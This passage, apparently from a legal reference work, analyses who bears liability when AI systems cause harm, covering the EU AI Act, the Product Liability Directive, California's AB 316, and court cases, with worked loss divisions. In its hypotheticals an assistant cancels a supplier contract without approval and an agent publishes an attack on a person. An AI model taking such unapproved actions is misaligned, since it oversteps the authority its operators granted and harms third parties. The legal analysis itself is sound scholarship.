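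Suppose a vendor sells clinics an assistant that asks patients about their symptoms and decides how urgently they need help. The vendor gets the model from an outside developer, drug information from another company's live database, and an output filter from a third company. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, reports stomach pain and dark stools after several days on ibuprofen. She may be bleeding internally and should go to hospital at once. The assistant offers her an appointment next week, and she suffers serious harm.

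Annex III lists systems for the triage of emergency patients, so the assistant is probably high-risk. It is probably also a medical device. The European Parliament and Council's amending regulation requires providers of systems in both groups to follow the assessment procedure for medical devices. That doesn't make clear which starting date applies, so a careful vendor would prepare for December 2027.

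| Company | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk system | Manufacturer, liable for the assistant and for components within its control |
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model, and a supplier that needs a written agreement | Also liable if the model is a defective component |
| Database company | Supplier that needs a written agreement | Also liable if the database is a defective related service |
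| Filter company | Supplier that needs a written agreement | Also liable if the filter is defective |
| Clinic | Deployer | Not liable just for using the assistant, but national negligence law may apply |

How far the suppliers are liable depends on what went wrong.

**The model misjudges the symptoms.** The model had all the information it needed but rated the case as routine. The vendor is liable if the assistant didn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and that standard is high for a product whose purpose is to recognise emergencies. One mistake doesn't prove a defect, since doctors also misjudge symptoms. As a component manufacturer, the developer isn't liable if it proves that the defect is due to the design of the finished product. It can argue that there was nothing wrong with the model and that the vendor chose a general model for a job that needed a specialised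 one.

**The database has lost a warning.** A faulty update that morning removed its entry about warfarin and ibuprofen. The database is much like the traffic data in the recitals, so it is probably a related service. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it comes from software or a related service within their control. The database company might argue that a missing entry is a fault in its information, not in its service. That argument helps the vendor less, because the patient is complaining about the assistant's advice and never saw the database.

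The model wrote that the patient should go to hospital immediately, but the filter removed the sentence because it was set to delete medical instructions. The filter company isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the vendor's instructions. If the setting was the filter company's own default, the patient can claim against both it and the vendor. The directive has no immunity like Section 230, which the filter company might have invoked in the version of the supplier check where a sentence was deleted.

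A disclaimer wouldn't protect the vendor from liability in any of these situations, because under the recitals a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The vendor also couldn't avoid liability by showing that nobody planned the error, because a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

If several companies are liable, they are liable jointly and severally, so the patient can demand the full amount from any one of them. Suppose she loses 90,000 euros and a court finds both the vendor and the filter company liable. She can collect all of it from the vendor, which can then try to recover a share from the filter company under national law. The companies can't limit her claim by contract, although a small software firm can agree with the vendor that the vendor won't seek a share from it. A mistake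 by somebody else, such as a nurse who overlooked an alert, doesn't reduce the patient's compensation, but the patient's own carelessness can.

### Where the two boundaries differ

The vendor is responsible under both laws because it sells the assistant under its own name. The laws differ once another company takes over the product. If a chain of clinics rebrands the assistant, the AI Act makes the chain the provider in place of the vendor, whereas the directive makes the chain a manufacturer alongside the vendor. The AI Act transfers responsibility because a regulator needs to know who must keep the documentation. The directive adds a responsible party because an injured person is better off with several companies to claim from.

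Under the directive, by contrast, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer, but they aren't liable if they prove that the defect lies in a part they didn't change. The original manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product.

The two laws also differ on open-source software. Article 25 exempts components released under an open-source licence from the written agreement, while the directive exempts open-source software only if the developer supplied it outside a commercial activity. If volunteers wrote the filter as a hobby, they are exempt from both rules, and the vendor that built it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A company that supplies the same filter in exchange for users' personal data may not need an agreement, but it can still be liable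 if the filter injures somebody.

Liability under the directive doesn't depend on whether a system is high-risk. The manufacturer of a cooking assistant that recommends a poisonous mushroom may have few duties under the AI Act, but could still have to compensate someone who ate the mushroom.

### Evidence and presumptions

The patient can't inspect the model's input or the filter's settings. Under the directive, once she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company may have to create a document by compiling records it already has. She could therefore get the logs that an investigator needs to trace a failure, if the company kept them.

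She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The company doesn't disclose the evidence it should.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals include products that lack a legally required means of logging.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use.

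If the defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court presumes the causal link as well. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the court then presumes it. According to the recitals, she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

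This gives companies a reason to keep records. But the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so until then a claimant can't base the presumption on a breach of them. The directive also doesn't cover disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit, so if the patient sues only the vendor, national law determines whether she can get the model developer's records.

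Businesses worry about how courts will use the presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on them. The worry is understandable, since "excessive" difficulty and a "likely" defect leave judges a lot of discretion. But patients would be worse off without the presumptions, because the vendor has nearly all the evidence.

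### Harms outside the directive

Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Compensation also covers financial losses that result from these kinds of damage, such as the patient's lost income.

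Damage to reputation isn't on the list. The recitals add that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. The haulier in the supplier check has no claim under the directive, because it is a company and lost only business. Its managing director can't claim for the damage to her reputation. She might have a claim if the false report caused her a medically recognised illness, but she would also have to persuade a court that an assistant that defames people is unsafe, not just inaccurate.

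The exclusion of economic loss matters a great deal for agents because many of their mistakes cause only financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's decision to leave customers with the losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses their money. Heyneman's payment to the Davos organisers would fall outside the directive for the same reason.

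People with these losses can still bring other claims, for example under contract, defamation or data protection law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the value chain. Parliament is divided over whether to try again, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

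### Which products, and in which countries

The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this to after 8 December, so products placed on the market on 9 December are also covered. The 1985 law continues to apply to older products. But under the recitals, a product counts as new once an update, or an AI system's continued learning, substantially modifies it. A triage assistant released in November 2026 could come under the new rules when the vendor replaces its model, if the change is substantial.

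A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, with no known public progress. Germany's parliament first debated a bill on 4 March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reported on 1 December that the new German rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

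Delays matter because people generally can't rely on a directive itself against a private company. If the patient lives in a country that hasn't passed a new law, the courts there must interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite it.

National laws will also differ, even though the directive mostly forbids stricter or milder rules. The most important difference for AI may be the development risk defence, under which a manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that are keeping the defence, some with exceptions, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft law doesn't include it. A vendor might therefore be able to argue in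 Germany, but not in Finland, that no test could have revealed the model's mistake about internal bleeding. Finland and Sweden have also worded the "excessive difficulties" rule in a way that may help claimants, and Reed Smith thinks this wording might conflict with the directive.

### California's AB 316

California has taken a smaller step with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Under the statute, people and companies facing a lawsuit over AI that they built, changed or used can't defend themselves by arguing that it acted autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*, Public.Law). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office presented the law as a response to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

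If the triage case arose in California, AB 316 would cover the vendor, the model developer and the clinic. None of them could defend itself by saying that the assistant had made its own decision. But the statute doesn't give the patient a new claim. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a plaintiff who alleges negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. AB 316 has no equivalent of the directive's presumptions or disclosure rules.

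Defendants keep every other defence, and can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The state senate added amendments on 2 September 2025 to make this clearer (California Legislature, 2025). The vendor can't argue that the model acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the model did. Much the same facts could support both arguments, so courts will have to decide when evidence of unforeseeable behaviour amounts to the forbidden defence.

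Yao observes that the law leaves open how to divide responsibility between the user, the developer and the system's design. Yao's category of autonomous drift shows how difficult that could be. An operator who argues that an agent drifted from its instructions seems to be blaming the agent's autonomy, which AB 316 forbids. But the same argument is evidence, which AB 316 allows, that the developer was at fault for building an agent that drifts.

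## What the cases share, and criteria for locating responsibility

The AI Act and the Product Liability Directive assign responsibility by role, so a company that sells an AI product under its own name can usually tell it is the provider or manufacturer. But the directive doesn't cover the haulier's lost business, and AB 316 only removes one defence. When the harm is to someone's reputation or finances, who is responsible still depends on the layer where something went wrong and the claim the injured person brings.

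| Layer | Case | Claim | Decisive fact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search link | *Defteros* | Defamation | Google's result only pointed to the article | Google won |
| Hosting | *Russmedia* | Data protection | The marketplace influenced how personal data spread | Marketplace responsible |
| Domain lookup | Quad9, Dresden | Copyright | Quad9 neither stored nor transmitted the album | Quad9 won |
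| Page cache | *Mon Cheri* | Copyright | The photographs stayed online without the cache | Cloudflare won |
| Page cache | Manga publishers, Tokyo | Copyright | Cloudflare kept serving the pirate sites after notice and hadn't checked who ran them | Damages; appeal reported |
| Retrieval and model | AI Overviews, Munich | Company's reputation | No linked page made the main accusation | Injunction; Google announced an appeal |
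| Retrieval and model | AI Overviews, Berlin | Trademark | Google didn't use the brands to promote its own business | Google won |
| Model | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Copyright | OpenAI chose the training data, and the prompts contained no lyrics | GEMA mostly won; on appeal |
| Advertising text | *Bouck* | Aiding fraud, negligence | Meta's tool allegedly wrote some of the false promises | No immunity, but securities law ended the suit |
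| Advertising distribution | *Suddeth* | Harm from scam advertisements | Only the scammers decided what the advertisements said | Meta immune |
| Filter | *Enigma* | False advertising, interference with business | Malwarebytes allegedly blocked a rival to hurt it | No immunity; mixed rulings on the merits |
| Tool call | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Computer-crime law | The customer's browser contacted Amazon | Injunction lifted; suit continues |
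| Interface | *Moffatt* | Negligent misrepresentation | The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website | Air Canada paid |
| Whole agent | Attack on Scott Shambaugh | Possibly defamation | Nobody has publicly identified the operator | No ruling |

The type of claim explains several of the contrasts. A trademark owner has to prove commercial use, but a defamed company doesn't, so Google could win in Berlin and lose in Munich over the same product. The type of claim doesn't explain why Cloudflare won in California and lost in Tokyo, since both cases concerned copyright and cached pages. The evidence about how much the cache contributed was much stronger in Tokyo.

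### Alteration, control and presentation

Whether the system altered the content still distinguishes many of these cases, as long as the alteration itself caused the harm. Meta lost its immunity in *Bouck* because its tool had allegedly written false promises, but kept it in *Suddeth*, where Meta had only spread what the scammers wrote. The Munich court relied mainly on an accusation added by Google's model.

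Taken literally, though, the test fails for AI systems. Under Article 4 of the DSA, a conduit may neither select nor change the information it transmits. In the supplier check, the search company selects pages, the vendor's orchestrator selects passages, the model rewrites them and the filter deletes sentences. If the gateway company's cache matches by meaning, it selects an old answer for a new question. Only the contract-software company would clearly remain a carrier, so the test would make the other five companies contributors without helping a judge decide which of them should pay.

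Control has a similar problem. LG Berlin II has a good reason to require it in trademark law, since a court can order someone to stop using a mark only if that person is able to stop. But the Berlin judges looked for control over the content of the individual answer and found none, while the Munich judges looked at control over the algorithms and found that only Google had it. Because software writes each answer, hardly any company would meet a test that required control over particular sentences. Control is a useful criterion only if it means control over the settings and design choices that made the harm possible.

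It is just as hard to establish what a company knew before anyone complained, because nobody reads most AI answers before they appear. A precise complaint makes that knowledge easier to establish. The courts in Cologne and Tokyo both held it against Cloudflare that it kept serving the sites after receiving such a complaint.

Presentation is easier to judge from outside. Moffatt didn't have to find out who had built Air Canada's chatbot, because the airline offered it on its own website. Presentation also matters in EU trademark law. In its *Louboutin* judgment of December 2022, which LG Berlin II applied, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a marketplace selling its own goods next to those of other traders may itself be using a trademark in another trader's offer if an average user would connect the marketplace with the goods. This is likely if the marketplace shows all offers in a uniform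 style with its own logo, and also stores and ships the other traders' goods.

But presentation doesn't identify the supplier that made the mistake. It also depends on what an average user believes, and the two German courts disagreed about that.

### Supply chains and the accountability boundary

Researchers have long described a "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that AI services make this problem worse. Software companies used to control the products they built from other people's components, but now each supplier tends to keep control of its own component and rent it out as a service, which it can change after the product is on sale. Even a home thermostat may rely on a weather service that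 relies on someone else's thermometers.

Three features of these supply chains matter for liability:

- **Limited visibility.** A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the companies one step further away. Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which it can't see the "accountability horizon".
- **Changing membership.** The companies involved can differ from one run to the next. In the supplier check, a cached answer involves neither the search company nor a new run of the model.
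- **Unequal dependence.** A small developer may depend entirely on a large AI provider that has many other customers. The provider can therefore dictate the contract.

Cobbe and colleagues conclude that responsibility should follow what each company actually does for the others. They suggest separating the parts that shape the outcome from those a customer could swap without affecting it. If the vendor rented its servers from a different cloud company, the false sentence about the haulier would be the same, but a different model might not have written it. They offer no concrete rules, and their idea of interchangeability has a gap. If every available model would have confused the two companies, the model would be interchangeable even though it made the mistake.

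They also criticised the draft AI Act because a customer that put a system to a new use could become responsible for how somebody else had trained it. The final Act of 2024 partly addresses this criticism by requiring the original provider to help such a customer, unless the provider has ruled out high-risk uses.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, look at the problem from the point of view of companies deciding which tasks to outsource. They distinguish the interface boundary, where users start a task and software passes it on, from the accountability boundary, where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off lie. AI agents make it easy to combine services from many suppliers, which moves the interface boundary, but the accountability boundary may stay where it was.

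A company can safely buy a task from outside if it can verify the output cheaply and transfer responsibility for it. Verification cost is what the company must spend to find out whether the output is correct, complete and defensible. Responsibility transferability is how far the company can shift the duty to stand behind the output, for example through a warranty or insurance. If either condition fails, Hydari and Muzaffar expect the company to keep control of the evidence and the final decision. A lawyer, for instance, remains responsible for a court filing even if an outside tool has checked every citation perfectly.

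They list supplier approval among the decisions companies should keep, while document search and data extraction can go to outside services. On this view, the manufacturer was right to buy the search but should have decided for itself whether to drop the haulier. The assistant made that decision when it cancelled the contract, but the manufacturer was still responsible for it.

Hydari and Muzaffar also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when employees write business rules into prompts. An instruction on how to rank suppliers may have no owner, no earlier versions on file and no record of testing. After an accident, the company may be unable to find out who told the system to do what it did.

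Their theory predicts how companies will organise themselves, and they support it with illustrations rather than data. It is less helpful for an outsider like the haulier, who signed none of the contracts that the vendor and the model developer can use to move responsibility between themselves.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* comes closer to a rule for dividing responsibility. It proposes that regulators look at each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while the regulated user of the AI stays primarily responsible. These factors often point to different companies. Knowledge, for example, is divided between the developer, who knows the model's weaknesses, and the user, who knows how it plans to use the model. It would help to rank the factors.

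### Five criteria

The criteria below are this reference's own proposal, and no court or legislature has adopted them. They apply once the injured person has shown a legal wrong. Where the law requires carelessness, the injured person would need to prove only that one of the companies with a share in the loss was careless.

1. **Origin: who introduced the harmful element?** The harmful element is whatever made the result wrongful, such as a false sentence, a missing caveat or an action that nobody approved. A company that selected or shortened something else along the way isn't responsible for that reason alone.
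2. **Configuration: who chose or configured the layer where the element appeared?** This is the company that decided on the behaviour that mattered, even if another company's software carried it out.
3. **Correction: who could have detected and corrected it most cheaply?** The answer may change when somebody complains.
4. **Presentation: who presented the result as its own?**
5. **Last resort: would the injured person otherwise have nobody to sue?** The company that presented the result may be anonymous, bankrupt or out of reach.

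Responsibility falls first on whoever introduced an error, then on whoever could have corrected it. Otherwise, the company with the best checking tools would be held responsible for everyone's mistakes, and companies would have a reason not to build such tools.

Under the presentation criterion, the injured person can sue the company that presented the output for the full loss. That company can then recover money from the others (recourse) according to their shares, which depend on configuration and correction. If the presenting company is out of reach, the injured person may claim the full amount from any company that has a share, but a company without one never pays. The injured person also keeps any direct claim under existing law, such as a libel claim against a news site.

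This separation deals with the accountability horizon. The haulier sees only the name on the product, while the vendor has contracts with its suppliers and at least some of the logs. The Product Liability Directive already uses a similar arrangement for injuries. The proposal would extend it to lost business and damaged reputations, which many legislatures have deliberately kept outside strict liability because such losses can spread widely.

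### Dividing a loss of 100,000 euros

Suppose the haulier proves a loss of 100,000 euros in each variant of the supplier check, every company can pay, and no contract limits recourse. Suppose also that 70% of the loss is attributed to configuration and 30% to the missed correction, and that two companies responsible for the same step split its share equally. The percentages are arbitrary, and a court would adjust them to the facts.

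| Variant | Pays the haulier first | Final division in euros |
|---|---|---|
| False page | Vendor | Trade-news site 70,000; vendor 30,000 |
| Merged companies | Vendor | Vendor 65,000; model developer 35,000 |
| Outdated answer | Vendor | Vendor 100,000 |
| Deleted sentence | Vendor | Vendor 70,000; filter company 30,000 |
| Cancelled contract | Manufacturer | Vendor 65,000; model developer 17,500; manufacturer 17,500 |

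In the case of the false page, the harmful element first appeared in the trade-news article, which the site chose to publish. The vendor sells a product for checking suppliers and could easily have compared any report of insolvency with the official register, so it pays the 30,000 euros for correction. The search company pays nothing, because it could not easily have known that the article was false. If the site has no money, the vendor bears the whole loss. That is hard on the vendor, but the haulier had less influence over which sources the assistant used.

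**The merged companies.** The error first appeared in the model's answer. The developer had trained the model, and the vendor had chosen it and given it two pages about companies with similar names, so each bears 35,000 euros for configuration. The vendor bears another 30,000 euros because it could also have compared the registration numbers. If the developer had warned its customers that the model confuses similar names, it could fairly ask the vendor to bear the developer's 35,000 euros as well.

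**The outdated answer.** The publisher made the original mistake, but it had corrected it on Tuesday and couldn't reach the copy in the cache. Wednesday's answer was wrong because the system reused Monday's. The vendor had switched the cache on and chosen how long it kept answers. It could also have prevented the reuse by treating insolvency as financial news, which would have limited storage to about 90 minutes under the formula that Mansoor and colleagues used. The gateway company only followed the vendor's settings. But if the haulier had warned the gateway company before Wednesday's question, deleting the answer would have been the easiest correction, and responsibility for 30,000 euros would move to that company.

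In the case of the deleted sentence, the model's answer was accurate until the filter removed the caveat. If the vendor chose this setting, it bears the 70,000 euros for configuration, even though the filter company's software deleted the sentence. The filter company bears the 30,000 euros for correction because it could have protected all its customers with one software change, marking every deletion with a visible gap. It would owe the full 100,000 if unmarked deletion was the only option and it hadn't told the vendor.

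**The cancelled contract.** This loss required two mistakes: the model merged the companies, and the assistant cancelled a contract without approval. Each mistake accounts for 50,000 euros. For the merger, the vendor pays 32,500 and the developer 17,500, as before. For the cancellation, the vendor and the manufacturer share 35,000 equally, because the vendor built the assistant without a compulsory confirmation step and the manufacturer let it cancel contracts. The vendor pays the other 15,000 because it could have added the confirmation step at the lowest cost. The manufacturer pays the haulier first, because the cancellation went out in its name, and then recovers 82,500 euros from the vendor and the developer.

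The manufacturer could also have prevented the loss in the other four variants by telephoning the haulier. It pays nothing in those variants because a company is normally free to stop buying from a supplier, even for a bad reason. It would bear a share of the loss only if it owed the haulier a duty, as it did under the contract.

The result for the false page also differs from the division that Hu and colleagues propose, in which the search company's share would depend on whether it could have foreseen this kind of harm. False reports in general are easy to foresee, so a search company could have to pay for many pages it had no practical way to check.

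### Munich, Berlin and *Bouck*

The criteria lead to the same result as the Munich ruling. The false connection between the publishers and the dubious companies first appeared in the overview. Google had configured the system, could have compared the text with its sources, and presented the answer on its own page, so no other company needs to be considered.

However, the proposed criteria would go further than the court in two respects. SKW Schwarz reads the judgment as setting a low threshold for attribution, at least where a text adds content of its own, gives recommendations or contains hallucinations. Under the criteria, Google would also have to answer first for an overview that faithfully repeats a false report. Second, Google could owe damages from the first day. LG München I only had to decide on an injunction and left open whether the duty to check begins with a complaint.

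The criteria fit the Berlin ruling less well. They don't contradict the outcome, but only because the court found no trademark infringement and they therefore don't apply, which is weak support for them. In trademark law, a court can't first establish a wrong and then look for the responsible company, because the wrong is a particular company's own commercial use of the mark. The criteria are therefore unsuitable for such claims. They also conflict with the Berlin court's reasoning, because they would treat an overview in Google's format, on Google's page, as something Google presents as its own.

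In *Bouck*, the advertisements appeared in the scammers' names, so the investors would first have to sue the scammers. If nobody can find them, the last-resort criterion leads to Meta, whose tool had allegedly written some of the false promises and whose review had approved the advertisements. That agrees with the March 2026 immunity ruling and resembles Judge Seeborg's treatment of the negligence claim. In a passage Goldman quotes, the judge let that claim continue because Meta had allegedly done "more than just sit idle". The criteria can't explain the dismissal in June, because Congress had barred such suits for reasons unrelated to who contributed what.

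The mismatch between the criteria and current law is clearest in *Suddeth*. Meta hadn't written any of those advertisements, but if its review could easily have caught them, the correction criterion would make it bear a share of the loss. Section 230 gives Meta immunity, so a US court couldn't adopt that part of the proposal without a change in the law. Congress might have good reason to refuse, since a duty to catch whatever is easy to catch would bring back some of the pressure that *Prodigy* put on services that moderate. One compromise would apply the correction criterion to pure hosts only after a precise complaint.

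### Small companies and cautious products

A shop that adds a rented chatbot to its website is in Air Canada's position, but lacks the airline's legal resources. It would have to pay the customer first and then pursue the chatbot's vendor. If the customer lost 800 euros, pursuing the vendor could cost more than the shop would recover. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that the companies that adapt a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer. Cobbe and colleagues add that an AI provider's customers, such as the shop, typically have no access to the provider's systems.

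The correction criterion offers such companies some protection, because a shop that can't inspect a model is rarely the one that could have corrected it most cheaply. But they would still have to pay first. Legislators could let small businesses hand a claim over to the vendor, or vendors could include insurance in the price. Hydari and Muzaffar expect warranties and insurance to make responsibility easier to transfer over time. Until then, some small companies would probably not offer a chatbot.

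Liability could also make AI products so cautious that they become less useful. Tushnet wrote that the *Bouck* ruling should be "raising flags in a lot of boardrooms". How a company reacts depends on what its errors cost and how easily it can prevent them. Suppose one answer in a million causes a loss of 100,000 euros. The expected cost is then

100,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.10 euros per answer.

If looking up the official register costs 2 cents per answer and prevents nine out of ten such errors, the vendor saves 9 cents by spending 2, so it will add the check and keep answering. If harmful errors were a hundred times as common, the expected cost would be 10 euros per answer, and the vendor might stop answering questions about insolvency, which may be the right decision for a product that is wrong so often.

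The calculation leaves out the vendor's incentive to withhold some answers that do more good than harm. A correct warning about an insolvent supplier can save a customer a large sum, but the vendor earns only its subscription fee, while it pays for the full damage of a false warning. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating a warning more leniently when it clearly attributes its claims, as in "a trade-news site reports that the haulier is insolvent, but the official register has no entry".

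### Causes that nobody can prove

The criteria assume that someone can find out where the harmful element came from, which is often difficult. LG Berlin II notes that Google's system writes a new text for every query, so nobody can reliably reproduce an earlier answer. Hu and colleagues describe a further problem, in which every component passes its own safety review but the combination still causes harm.

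If the presenting company pays first, the haulier doesn't have to solve this puzzle. The companies, which have better evidence, would argue about it among themselves. Suppose the vendor in the merged-companies variant kept no record of the pages it supplied and so can't prove that the model made the mistake. It would lose its recourse of 35,000 euros, which gives it a reason to keep such records next time. If the developer held the missing evidence and refused to produce it, the court could presume that the model was at fault.

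According to Jotwell, the many-hands problem has led some scholars to argue for strict liability or enterprise liability, under which a whole business enterprise is liable for the harm it causes. This would avoid most of the tracing, but it would also weaken the incentive for individual suppliers, because a filter company that marks its deletions would be no better off than one that doesn't.

The proposal fails if the presenting company is unknown and the others have no money or no clear share of responsibility. Shambaugh could prove what the agent published, but the public record doesn't identify its operator or the model that wrote the attack. The last-resort criterion might make OpenClaw's developers responsible, because they let agents publish without approval by default. If they are volunteers, a judgment against them would bring little compensation and might discourage others from sharing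 free software. A compensation fund, which Yao also considers, would suit such a case better.

### Contracts that shift the loss back

Large suppliers can undo much of this allocation through their contracts. Cobbe and colleagues describe standard agreements in which AI providers disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services and reserve the right to change or withdraw those services. These terms don't bind the haulier, but they can take away the vendor's recourse against the supplier.

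Suppose the model developer's terms limit its liability to the past year's fees, which for the vendor were 12,000 euros. In the merged-companies variant, the vendor pays the haulier 100,000 euros and recovers 12,000 instead of 35,000. Its loss rises from 65,000 to 88,000 euros, although its influence on the model's training hasn't increased.

A complete ban on such limits would be excessive. Two large companies may sensibly agree that the one with cheaper insurance should carry a risk, and a young supplier may not survive unlimited recourse claims from a giant customer. The Product Liability Directive already lets small software companies limit recourse by contract.

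A narrower rule would apply only to standard terms that the weaker company couldn't negotiate. It would prevent a supplier from shifting the cost of a setting or design choice that the supplier alone controlled. The vendor would keep its claim for the developer's 35,000 euros, but it couldn't use the rule to avoid the 65,000 that resulted from its own decisions. Data protection law offers a precedent. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the Court of Justice of the EU has consistently looked at what a company does rather than the role its contract assigns to it. A small vendor would still need the time and money to enforce the rule against a supplier that could stop doing business with it.
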